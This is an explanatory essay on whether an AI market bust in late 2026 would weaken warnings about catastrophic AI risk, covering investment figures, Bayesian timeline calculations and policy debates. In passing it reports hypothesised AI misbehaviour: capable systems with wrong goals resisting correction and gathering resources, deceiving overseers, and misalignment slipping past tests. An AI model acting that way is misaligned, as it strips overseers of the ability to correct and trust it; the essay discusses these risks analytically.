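# AI bubble talk and the credibility of warnings about AI risk

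## What an AI bust would be and why it touches warnings about AI

An AI bust would be a sharp, lasting fall in investment in artificial intelligence and in the market value of the companies that build and supply it. Economists, investors and central bankers spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing about whether one was coming. The debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is older than the boom and largely separate. A share price reflects what buyers expect a company to earn, and a technology can lose its investors a lot of money and still be dangerous. Yet people can easily treat a bust as evidence against the warnings. They may reason that if AI shares collapse, the industry oversold its products, and those who warned about the power of those products either believed the advertising or helped to spread it.

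No bust had happened by early December 2026, so no one had yet been able to see whether the public would draw that conclusion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns about AI's financing and about the technology itself a few sentences apart, and nothing in the first warning weakens the second. The Bank called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought that stress in one market had become more likely to spread to others. It also wrote that the most advanced models had continued to grow more capable since July, and that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

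### Financing busts and capability plateaus

Two different events could look like the end of the AI boom. In a financing bust, debt, overbuilding or weak revenue makes investment fall while AI capabilities keep improving. In a capability plateau, progress in what new AI models can do slows for a long time, whatever happens to investment.

A financial bust and a stall in technical progress can each happen without the other, as older technologies show. In the 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use. Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), in *Dizzying deal delirium*, attribute the trouble partly to circular financing and partly to a technical breakthrough that multiplied what each line could carry, which made much of the new cable unnecessary for decades. Investors lost money partly because the technology improved. Passenger jets show the reverse. Concorde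 aside, they cruise no faster today than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, but the airline business has grown many times over since. AI models could likewise stop improving while companies kept earning good money from the ones they had.

A fall in funding and a failure of the technology can also happen together. In the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s, disappointing results and shrinking budgets made each other worse. People who remember those winters have some excuse for assuming that a fall in funding means the technology has failed.

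### The AI risk case and timelines

Safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners and policy experts who argue for precautions against advanced AI. Their argument, the AI risk case, runs roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nothing known rules out their succeeding, or going well past the human level.
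2. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably give a system the goals they intend or check which goals it has.
3. A very capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction and to gather resources. People could also use such a system to do deliberate harm.
4. Competition pushes developers to release systems before they know how to control them.
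5. Advanced AI could therefore cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, unless people take precautions beforehand.

People who accept the argument disagree widely about the odds. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, Sonnenfeld and Henriques report.

The five steps don't include dates, which come from a timeline, a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A good timeline is a probability distribution rather than a single year. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2050. People with short timelines put substantial probability on arrival within about five years.

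Three other groups have a stake in what a bust would prove. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and regard most warnings of catastrophe as exaggerated or as a pretext for regulation. AI ethics critics concentrate on harms already under way, such as discrimination, energy use and the concentration of corporate power, and many of them think talk of AGI is mostly advertising. One such critic, Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, argued in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, that small, narrow models often work better, and asked why anyone needs AI infrastructure on the present scale. Investors may hold any view about catastrophe, but their returns depend on the narrower question of whether AI will be profitable.

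After a bust, accelerationists and ethics critics, who agree on very little, could both use the overhype claim against safety advocates. This claim holds that AI's present abilities or near prospects are much smaller than advertised. It would suit the ethics critics better, because an accelerationist who had promised abundance by 2030 would also have to explain that promise.

### The money at stake in late 2026

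Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported on 30 October in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, and puts Alphabet's commitments at nearly eight times what they were a year earlier. The total includes spending unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and some of the leases run for 30 years.

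Big technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July, with another $745 billion expected in 2026 alone, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026).

Even these companies cannot pay for all of it out of income, so they borrow. Free cash flow, the money left after a business covers its running costs and capital spending, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, as it did earlier at Oracle. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects AI bond issues by the hyperscalers, the firms that run the largest data centres, to more than double this year to over $305 billion, and puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

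Some of the money also returns to the companies that invest it. West described one such deal to Hendrix, in which the chip maker Nvidia pays OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for each gigawatt of computing capacity it brings online, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips to build that capacity. Both companies grow as long as OpenAI's customers keep paying. If they stop, OpenAI orders fewer chips, Nvidia's sales forecasts drop, its stake in OpenAI loses value, and loans to either company become riskier. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) of the International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 circular deals struck since 2023 in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. Companies had received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and had promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return.

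The outcome then depends on revenue. In November 2025 the economist Ryan Cummings told Hendrix that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were about to spend close to $400 billion in a year while earning perhaps $20 billion from AI products, and that OpenAI was heading for another $20 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown to about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, but that was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

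### The market fall of autumn 2026

Share prices had begun to fall before that news. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reported that in the last week of October Alphabet fell 13% in a day, its worst one-day fall on record, after growth in search advertising slowed, and that Intel fell 29% the next day. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value that week. Share prices kept falling after Anthropic's stock market debut on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

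*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compared how far share prices had fallen from their peaks with how far they had fallen by the end of 2000, during the dot-com crash. Intel was down 64%, compared with 60% in 2000; Oracle was down 60%, compared with 37%; and Nvidia was down 48%, compared with 62%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had lost 12%, compared with almost 15% then. One big difference so far, according to Mackintosh, was that a recession followed the dot-com crash and dragged prices down again in 2001.

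Prices then rebounded. The week to 27 November was Wall Street's best in more than a year, according to *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026), though the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008. On Friday 4 December, the OpenAI report helped push the Nasdaq down 2.4%, and Nvidia lost almost 8%. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq finished almost exactly where they had been a week earlier.

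This is not yet a bust on the definition above. The fall in market value has been sharp, but it is only weeks old for many of these companies, and investment has not fallen at all. Professional investors think that may change. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a November survey by Bank of America in which 52% of fund managers expected one or more of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure to announce spending cuts by the following spring. A record net 38% said that companies were overinvesting.

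### Who calls it a bubble

Gary Gensler, the former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN in November, "It's already a bubble" (Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, thinks it is already deflating, and that the sooner it deflates, the less it will hurt. Researchers at Cambridge and London Business School estimated a 97% probability of a bubble as of September 2026, compared with 94% for the run-up to the dot-com crash (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). They had a language model go through some 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist*, pick out the roughly 468,000 that discussed financial markets in any substance, and score those for signs of speculative talk. The 97% therefore measures how journalists write about markets, and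 the researchers found that financial writers often raise false alarms.

Several of the people spending the money partly agree. In October 2025 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the boom "kind of an industrial bubble", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people would overinvest and lose money, though neither saw this as a reason to doubt AI. Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, rejected the idea of a bubble and told sceptics they were "thinking too small".

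Central bankers divide along similar lines. At a meeting in Portugal in July 2026, US Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh said the world was in the "first to second inning of this revolution" (Pearl, 2026, *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers*). Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada said the internet had proved better than anybody imagined, "but we still got the dotcom bubble", which describes a financing bust. Stringham, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, also distinguishes the technology from its financing, and thinks investors doubt the spending plans rather than the technology.

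### How the sales pitch and the warning became linked

Many informed people keep the two questions apart, but others run them together because companies and safety advocates have been making the same prediction. Companies raise money by telling investors that AI will soon do most of what people do, and advocates tell legislators much the same when they ask for precautions.

The economists Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied 58 technology booms and identified four conditions for a bubble: uncertainty about how the technology will make money, companies that depend entirely on that technology, inexperienced investors, and a "coordinating narrative" that persuades all kinds of people to invest at once. The journalist Brian Merchant, who applied their framework to AI with Goldfarb's help, told Hendrix that ChatGPT had started the narrative and that AGI had since become its focus. Fear of missing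 out on AGI was enough to make investors join in, even if they did not believe in it.

Sometimes the same person promotes AI and warns about it. Amodei, who puts the chance of disaster at one in four, heads a company worth more than a trillion dollars. He has also predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which a listener could take as a warning or as a pitch to investors.

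Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives a rough estimate of how far a bust should move such a listener. Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will be enormously powerful soon, which is odds of 2 to 3. She also thinks a financing bust has a 30% chance of happening if that is true and a 50% chance if it is false. When the bust comes, she multiplies her odds by 30/50, which gives 2 to 5, or about 29%, a modest drop. Suppose instead that she sees a capability plateau, which she had given a 5% chance if powerful AI was near and a 50% chance if it was not. Her 40% then drops to about 6%. Anyone can look up Nvidia's share price, but it takes some expertise to tell whether models are still improving. A listener who sees only the price may well lower her estimate as if capabilities had plateaued, when the evidence supports only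 the smaller drop.

A financing bust could also slow AI down directly, because developers need money for the chips and electricity used to train and run large models. The writer Cory Doctorow, whom Pearl quotes, expects most of the big models to disappear once the mania stops because nobody will be able to afford the data centres. If Doctorow is right, even a purely financial crash would be a good reason to expect advanced AI later, though it would not change the other steps in the case for AI risk.

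Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to weak technology. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) lists concern about tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections among the causes of the November losses. To that extent, investors were selling because they expected politicians to take AI more seriously.

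## Does the case for AI risk depend on short timelines?

Most of the case for AI risk does not depend on short timelines, and the people who make it disagree about dates by decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are about as pessimistic as anyone in the field. Yet in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that smarter-than-human AI might take another ten years or might follow from a breakthrough tomorrow. In interviews for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that even AGI within 30 years would be urgent.

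Timelines affect how urgent the risk is, what people should do about it and how much attention it deserves. A bust could therefore change the practical consequences of the argument for AI risk while barely weakening the argument itself.

### Which premises a bust touches

The table takes three premises from the AI risk case and adds a fourth, that preparation takes years.

| Premise | Effect of a financing bust | Effect of a capability plateau |
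|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build AGI | Later arrival | Later arrival, and more doubt that present methods can get there |
| 2. It may pursue goals they did not intend | None | Little |
| 3. People may fail to control it | Indirect, in either direction | More time to prepare, so failure is somewhat less likely |
| 4. Preparing for it takes years | None | None |

A financing bust would slow developers down, but researchers would still know how to train the models they have. A plateau would do more to weaken the claim that developers can build AGI. If models stopped improving while companies kept spending, that would be good evidence that present methods are not enough to build it.

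A person can reject the premise that AGI is near and still think the AI industry needs restraining. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. A reader objected in the comments that the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of non-verbal reasoning, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Despite his doubts, Newport wants outside intervention in the AI companies, because he thinks their pursuit of superintelligence leads them into reckless experiments.

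Neither kind of bust has much bearing on whether AI would have the goals its developers intend. Even two groups with rival views of AI's future agree that this problem, known as alignment, remains open. One group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The other, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to change society gradually over decades. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they jointly stated that nobody has solved alignment for current systems, and that on the present course AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests do not detect.

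A plateau could matter here if developers eventually got past it with a very different kind of AI. The faults of today's models would then be a poorer guide to the faults of the new systems, which might be easier or harder to steer.

Whether people can control such a system depends on what they have learned by the time it arrives. Delay gives researchers more time to learn, but a financing bust might put some of them out of work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites a 2022 estimate that companies employed about a quarter of the researchers working on alignment and extinction risk.

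### An illustrative calculation

The earlier example of Bayes' rule covered only whether powerful AI was near. Dividing the future into three periods shows what happens to the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving within 5 years, 45% in 5 to 35 years, and 15% later or never. She puts the chance of a financing bust at 30% in the first case, 50% in the second, and 60% in the third. The chance is lower when AI is near because investors are less likely to pull out of a technology that is about to become enormously valuable.

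When the bust comes, she multiplies each prior by the matching chance of a bust:

- within 5 years: 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.120
- in 5 to 35 years: 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225
- later or never: 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.090

The three products add up to 0.435. Dividing each by that sum gives her new probabilities of about 28%, 52% and 21%. Her chance of arrival within 35 years falls only from 85% to 79%. If she puts the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 10%, her total risk falls from 8.5% to 7.9%.

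Now suppose the bust reveals a plateau. She had put the chance of a plateau at 5% if AI was coming within 5 years, 40% if in 5 to 35 years, and 80% if later or never. She follows the same steps to get the last column below.

| | Before | After a financing bust | After a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 5 years | 40% | 28% | 6% |
| Arrival in 5 to 35 years | 45% | 52% | 56% |
| Later or never | 15% | 21% | 38% |
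| Catastrophe from AI arriving within 5 years | 4.0% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe from AI arriving within 35 years | 8.5% | 7.9% | 6.3% |

After a plateau, the probability of short timelines falls to nearly zero, but about three quarters of the total risk remains because most of that probability moves to the middle period.

That result depends on two assumptions. One is that the forecaster gave the middle period a substantial probability. Someone who thinks that AI will arrive soon or not at all might put 40% on the next 5 years, only 5% on the 30 years after that, and 55% on later or never. With the same chances of a bust and a plateau, this person's total risk falls from 4.5% to 3.1% after a financing bust and to 0.8% after a plateau. People who have heard only that AGI is coming in 2027 may think roughly this way, and a plateau would remove most of their reason to worry.

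Well-known forecasters mostly spread their estimates over a wide range of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Ord also reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, who has a reputation for very short timelines. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then, and a 10% chance that it takes more than about 25 years.

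The other assumption is that AI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived. It might well be safer later if people used the time to prepare. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% for AI that arrives within 5 years and 5% for AI that arrives in the 30 years after that. The first forecaster's total risk then starts at about 8.3% and falls to 6.7% after a financing bust and 3.8% after a plateau. On these numbers a plateau removes more than half the risk, but only on the assumption that people keep preparing through the quiet years.

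### Urgency, scarce attention and tests

Critics can accept all this arithmetic and still object that decisions depend on the near-term figures. In the forecaster's table, the risk from AI arriving within five years falls by 30% after a financing bust and by 84% after a plateau. A minister who expects four years in office and also has to handle a pandemic plan and a housing shortage has good reason to look at that row first. The right policy also depends on when the danger is expected. An emergency halt to training makes sense for a danger two years away but much less sense for one thirty years away, when the methods developers use and the countries they work in may differ from today's.

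Safety advocates used to accept that the case for spending time on AI risk depended on how soon advanced AI might arrive. *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025) describes the old debate as one over whether it might arrive within a couple of decades. People who thought it might wanted to start preparing, and people who thought it wouldn't considered preparation a waste of time. Toner considers both positions perfectly sensible. As late as 2016, one writer needed 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

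Some current versions of the case include a time frame. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent investigation and precautions. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for AI policy, assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.

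Both arguments would probably survive a bust, because they require only a small probability. If arrival is equally likely in each year of the middle period, the forecaster's chance of transformative AI within ten years is about 48% at the start, 36% after a financing bust and 16% after a plateau. But hardly any evidence could defeat an argument with a threshold as low as 1%. One commenter on the forum post objected on other grounds, arguing that current progress is not heading towards AGI, and so is poor evidence that AGI is near, and that AI risk is no longer a neglected cause with a special claim on new effort.

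A risk without a date is also hard to test, because every year without AGI is compatible with the claim that AGI will come eventually. A probability distribution over arrival dates is easier to test, though less so than a sceptic might like. Suppose five years pass without AGI. The forecaster removes the 40% she had put on those years and rescales the rest, which leaves a 75% chance of arrival in the next 30 years and a total risk of 7.5%. She has followed the rules of probability, but to anyone who remembers her talking about those five years, it will look as though her forecast failed and she barely changed her view.

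Ord says that forecasters who name a year usually mean the median of a wide distribution, but most listeners think the forecast has failed if AI hasn't arrived by that year. He thinks a policymaker who properly understood Kokotajlo's distribution would sum it up as having no idea when AI will come, and that this is a better summary than "4 years".

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-developed alternative to the case for AI risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but deny that this must lead to people losing control of it.

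"AI as Normal Technology" argues that technologies spread slowly because, after researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. The paper argues that this slowness also gives people many chances to catch dangerous systems. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them as quickly as possible, people would shut it down at once, long before they trusted it with something important. The paper treats deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and argues that audits, monitoring and limits on each system's access should contain the systems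 that misbehave.

A bust would not do much to support this view either. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They noted that many readers had come to agree with them after OpenAI's GPT-5 model proved disappointing, and said these readers may have misunderstood the thesis. It predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a poor model nor a breakthrough should change how much anyone believes it. They conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

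"AI as Normal Technology" objects to acting on the case for AI risk mainly on grounds of evidence. It calls a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and more measurements resolved the question. The paper treats nuclear war differently because the uncertainty there lies in how events will unfold. It puts catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid. It also argues that numerical estimates of AI risk are unfounded, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. On this view, the forecaster's 10% is a guess. Her calculation would still show how a bust should change her beliefs, but not whether those beliefs were justified in the first place.

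AI Futures Project replied that estimates of nuclear war have the same weakness. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. The reply also cites early March 2020, when some observers thought the new coronavirus would probably not become a disaster because too many assumptions about its spread were unproven. They were wrong, and waiting for proof did harm.

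The nuclear comparison is fair, although AI Futures Project admits that AI is the harder case. The pandemic is weaker evidence, because anyone can pick out a scare that came true, and the group itself mentions one that did not, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. It answers that people who are very unsure whether something is dangerous should not act as if they were sure it is safe. That is right, but it leaves open how much weight to give the danger, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor most want to know before a government restricts anyone.

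Slow adoption also protects people from some dangers better than others. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but thought AI's dangers abnormal enough to justify limits on what companies release. In their response, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They still want a stronger justification for restricting people because of harms that have not yet happened. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) similarly grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but denies that gradual early effects make AI a technology like any other.

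Timelines are part of the disagreement. When the two camps wrote their Asterisk statement, the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view would have failed if such a system were in use within a decade, but they expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Despite this gap, both camps agreed that governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing, that outside auditors should examine advanced systems, and that nobody should give AI control of critical systems now.

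### Starting early

A danger that is decades away can need work now if the work takes long enough. AI Futures Project made this argument in response to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. They had written that people at the start of that revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world, but that trying to foresee electricity or computers would have been futile. AI Futures Project took this to mean that the more dangerous kind of AI might be 50 to 100 years off. Supposing that were true, it pointed to climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the price of houses in large cities, all problems that people now wish an earlier generation had acted on when it was easier to do so.

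Suppose preparation takes ten years, and people are deciding whether to begin now or in five years. The choice matters only if AI arrives between ten and fifteen years from now, when preparation begun now would be finished but preparation begun later would not. In the illustrative forecast, the chance of this is initially 7.5%, and it rises to 8.6% after a financing bust or 9.4% after a plateau. A bust therefore slightly strengthens the case for beginning ten-year projects now, because it makes AI less likely to arrive before they are finished.

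Waiting for the date to become clear is also risky because forecasts can change quickly or prove wrong. According to Forethought, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. An official who had planned at the start of that period to begin preparing when AGI was 20 years away would have had little warning. In a smaller example from Yudkowsky and Soares, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

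The lead-time argument is weaker if the technology changes, because early work may then be wasted. Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before his essay. By 2035 the leading companies, the leading country and the basic design of AI systems could all be different. A reader who replied to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks most people should therefore focus on short timelines, where less will have changed and it is easier to see what would help. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that if AI research is not fully automated until 2045, safety researchers will have had two more decades to gather money and knowledge, but may lack good ways to spend the money, especially if the important work has moved to China.

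How much early work would be wasted depends on the kind of bust. A financing bust leaves the technology as it was, so research on today's models would still apply when investment recovered. If progress instead stalled until someone found a new method, much of that research could become obsolete. Trained people and working institutions would keep more of their value. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe, ten years earlier, he did not understand what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice.

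Even unfinished technical work may be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that researchers working with AI, or AI systems working alone, could later continue research that people had only begun. Without that early work, it argues, everyone would depend more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument offers some comfort if AI comes early, but it holds only if the AI systems doing the work are trustworthy enough to help.

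## How a bust could cost or earn safety advocates political influence

Safety advocates could lose their audience in an AI bust even if their arguments still held. They rely on political capital, meaning the trust, access and support that let a group influence policy. In 2025, two people who take the danger from AI seriously considered how a crash would affect that capital. One expected advocates to lose much of their influence, while the other thought a crash would give them the best chance they would ever get to restrict AI companies. Neither had a bust to observe, so both accounts rest on assumptions about how officials, journalists and voters would behave.

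### Trust built on fast progress

Anton Leicht gives the gloomier account in *Bubble Politics*, an August 2025 essay. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects AI to change the world soon but thinks that AI investments could still collapse. Investors buy chip makers, data centres and software companies rather than shares in AI as a whole, and many of these purchases are bets on futures that cannot all happen. Some investors assume that a few places, such as the United Arab Emirates, will run AI models for the whole world, while others assume that every country will want its own data centres. Similarly, if the companies that build the models keep most of the revenue, little will be left for companies that sell products built on those models. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, people holding the losing bets will sell.

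Politics could then make the losses worse. AI companies depend on governments for permits, energy, favourable copyright rules and large contracts. Officials who suspected that companies had oversold AI would offer less support, which would give investors another reason to sell. The AI boom also looks like earlier bubbles, so nervous investors might sell early whatever they thought of the technology.

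Leicht describes a financing bust in which he expects the leading developers to keep improving their models. They would have somewhat less computing power and fewer staff, but he says investors had already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centres, and many researchers are in the field for more than the pay. His point about committed money is harder to judge in late 2026, because some of the companies now have to borrow to meet such commitments, and a company in trouble can cancel or renegotiate its plans.

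In China, AI stock prices have already crashed while the technology appears to have kept advancing. The STAR50, an index of Chinese AI and semiconductor companies, fell 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in value, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). The Nasdaq was then only 6% below its peak. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, points out that Chinese AI was winning a growing share of the world market at the time. This suggests that the technology had not failed, though it doesn't prove that the models were improving.

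Leicht argues that a bust could hurt people who warned about AI progress even if that progress continues, because they earned trust by being right that AI would advance faster than most people expected. To keep persuading officials, nearly everyone working on advanced AI policy played up the most impressive test results, the largest investment figures and the strongest signs of government support, and avoided saying anything pessimistic. An official who was told that record investment proved AI was serious can fairly ask what a collapse in investment proves. Leicht adds that officials keep meeting notes and memos, and will compare what an adviser says after a bust with what that adviser said before it.

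Officials seem to believe strongly in AI's economic promise, and a bust could weaken that belief. Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, writes in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that policymakers of all parties assume AI will transform the economy, and that those who complain about its effects on the electric grid or on children "are critics, not skeptics". Scherer considers the assumption a mistake.

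### Leicht's four losses

Leicht expects a bust to damage the credibility of people who made predictions about AI, above all the AI developers, whose public predictions were the boldest. This assumes that officials will judge what their advisers told them by share prices. An adviser who had shown them only test results, without mentioning investment, would have less to explain.

Leicht also expects policies that promote AI to lose support. Governments gave the industry faster permits and subsidies because it promised economic dominance and national security. Environmentalists, copyright holders and unions lost many of the fights over such policies, and would treat the market losses as proof that they were right. Leicht counts this as damage to AI policy as a whole, though a safety advocate who wants slower development might welcome it.

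Policies against catastrophic risks would also suffer, because they lack dependable support on either the right or the left. In Leicht's account, people on the right object to the regulation, and people on the left doubt that AI is advancing as fast as Silicon Valley says. A bust would give both groups another excuse to oppose these policies. He also says that taking catastrophic risks seriously often requires believing the most optimistic forecasts of progress. This overstates how much the argument depends on those forecasts, since most of the risk in the earlier illustrative forecast remained even after a plateau. But legislators may well understand the argument that way, and his prediction depends only on what they believe.

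Finally, Leicht fears that a bust would strengthen anti-AI populism, by which he means crackdowns that draw on hostility to technology companies and appeal to both the populist left and the MAGA right. He thinks experts have held back such proposals so far because events have mostly proved the experts right. After a bust, a politician could dismiss those experts. This would hurt safety advocates only if populist laws did less to prevent a catastrophe than the laws they replaced, which Leicht assumes without showing.

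Leicht doesn't claim any of this is certain. He finds it very plausible that money leaving one part of the industry would quickly move to another. He thinks a small bust "could even prove productive" if serious people kept their credibility, because officials pay too much attention to products on sale and too little to what companies do with AI systems internally. He mostly advises exposed advocates to keep quiet until interest returns.

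### A crash as an opening

Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argued the opposite that April. Remmelt, a campaigner who has worked with the protest group Stop AI, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year. He reasoned that if their funding stopped, their executives would be too distracted to fight restrictions, journalists would turn on companies they had admired, and the public would be furious about the wasted money and the harm.

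He agrees with Leicht about how people would treat the warnings after a crash, writing that people will "dismiss and ridicule us for talking about risks of powerful AI". But he thinks advocates had been wasting their influence anyway. Many had taken positions inside companies and governments, and he thought that approach was already failing because OpenAI had closed the team it set up to control systems smarter than people, and Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wants a coalition of civic groups that often oppose one another, and he thinks it may need to use civil disobedience. In his view, AI safety people are too insular to build this coalition, and many activists would distrust them for having worked with the companies, so he proposed funding a movement outside AI safety.

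Many advocates put their hopes in a warning shot, an accident bad enough to frighten governments into acting. Remmelt thinks waiting for one is a poor strategy, because nobody knows when it will come and a convincing one would mean that AI was already very powerful. Companies might even raise more money afterwards to build supposedly safer versions. He would rather campaign while the industry is weak.

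His argument fails if the companies stay strong, and several readers thought they would. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that developers can quickly cut spending on training and research, while data centre owners have to run their facilities for years to recover their costs. A slump would hurt the owners and create a glut of cheap computing power, so developers might neither gain nor lose much overall. Remmelt admitted he had forgotten this, and it worried him because the chips would last at least three years and researchers no longer under pressure to release products might use them to invent more efficient kinds of AI. He also conceded that a crash alone would not stop the companies.

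Another reader, Mitchell Porter, argued that Google had plenty of money and that OpenAI and Anthropic had rich backers in Microsoft and Amazon. That was more reassuring in April 2025 than it is now that Google's parent company is borrowing to build. But even bankruptcy might change little. Shareholders lose everything, as Baker notes, but a company with a useful business keeps operating.

Knight Lee doubted that the public would care. Lee expected larger companies to buy the ones that failed, people to go on using AI, and outrage to come only from investors, who are used to losing money. Remmelt replied that artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families targeted with deepfakes were already angry, and that one big failure would spread through an industry that depended on promises of future profit. Lee then partly agreed and put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%.

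Lee's point about investors depends on who they are. Small investors dominate the Chinese market, and The Straits Times reports that few of them escaped the fall. One small-business owner had bought in partly because state-backed funds owned shares in the robot maker Unitree, which he took as a sign of official support. People like him have a grievance against the government as well as the companies. Americans hold AI shares through their retirement accounts. Baker estimates that a return to historically average price-to-earnings ratios would reduce the value of the American market by about $40 trillion.

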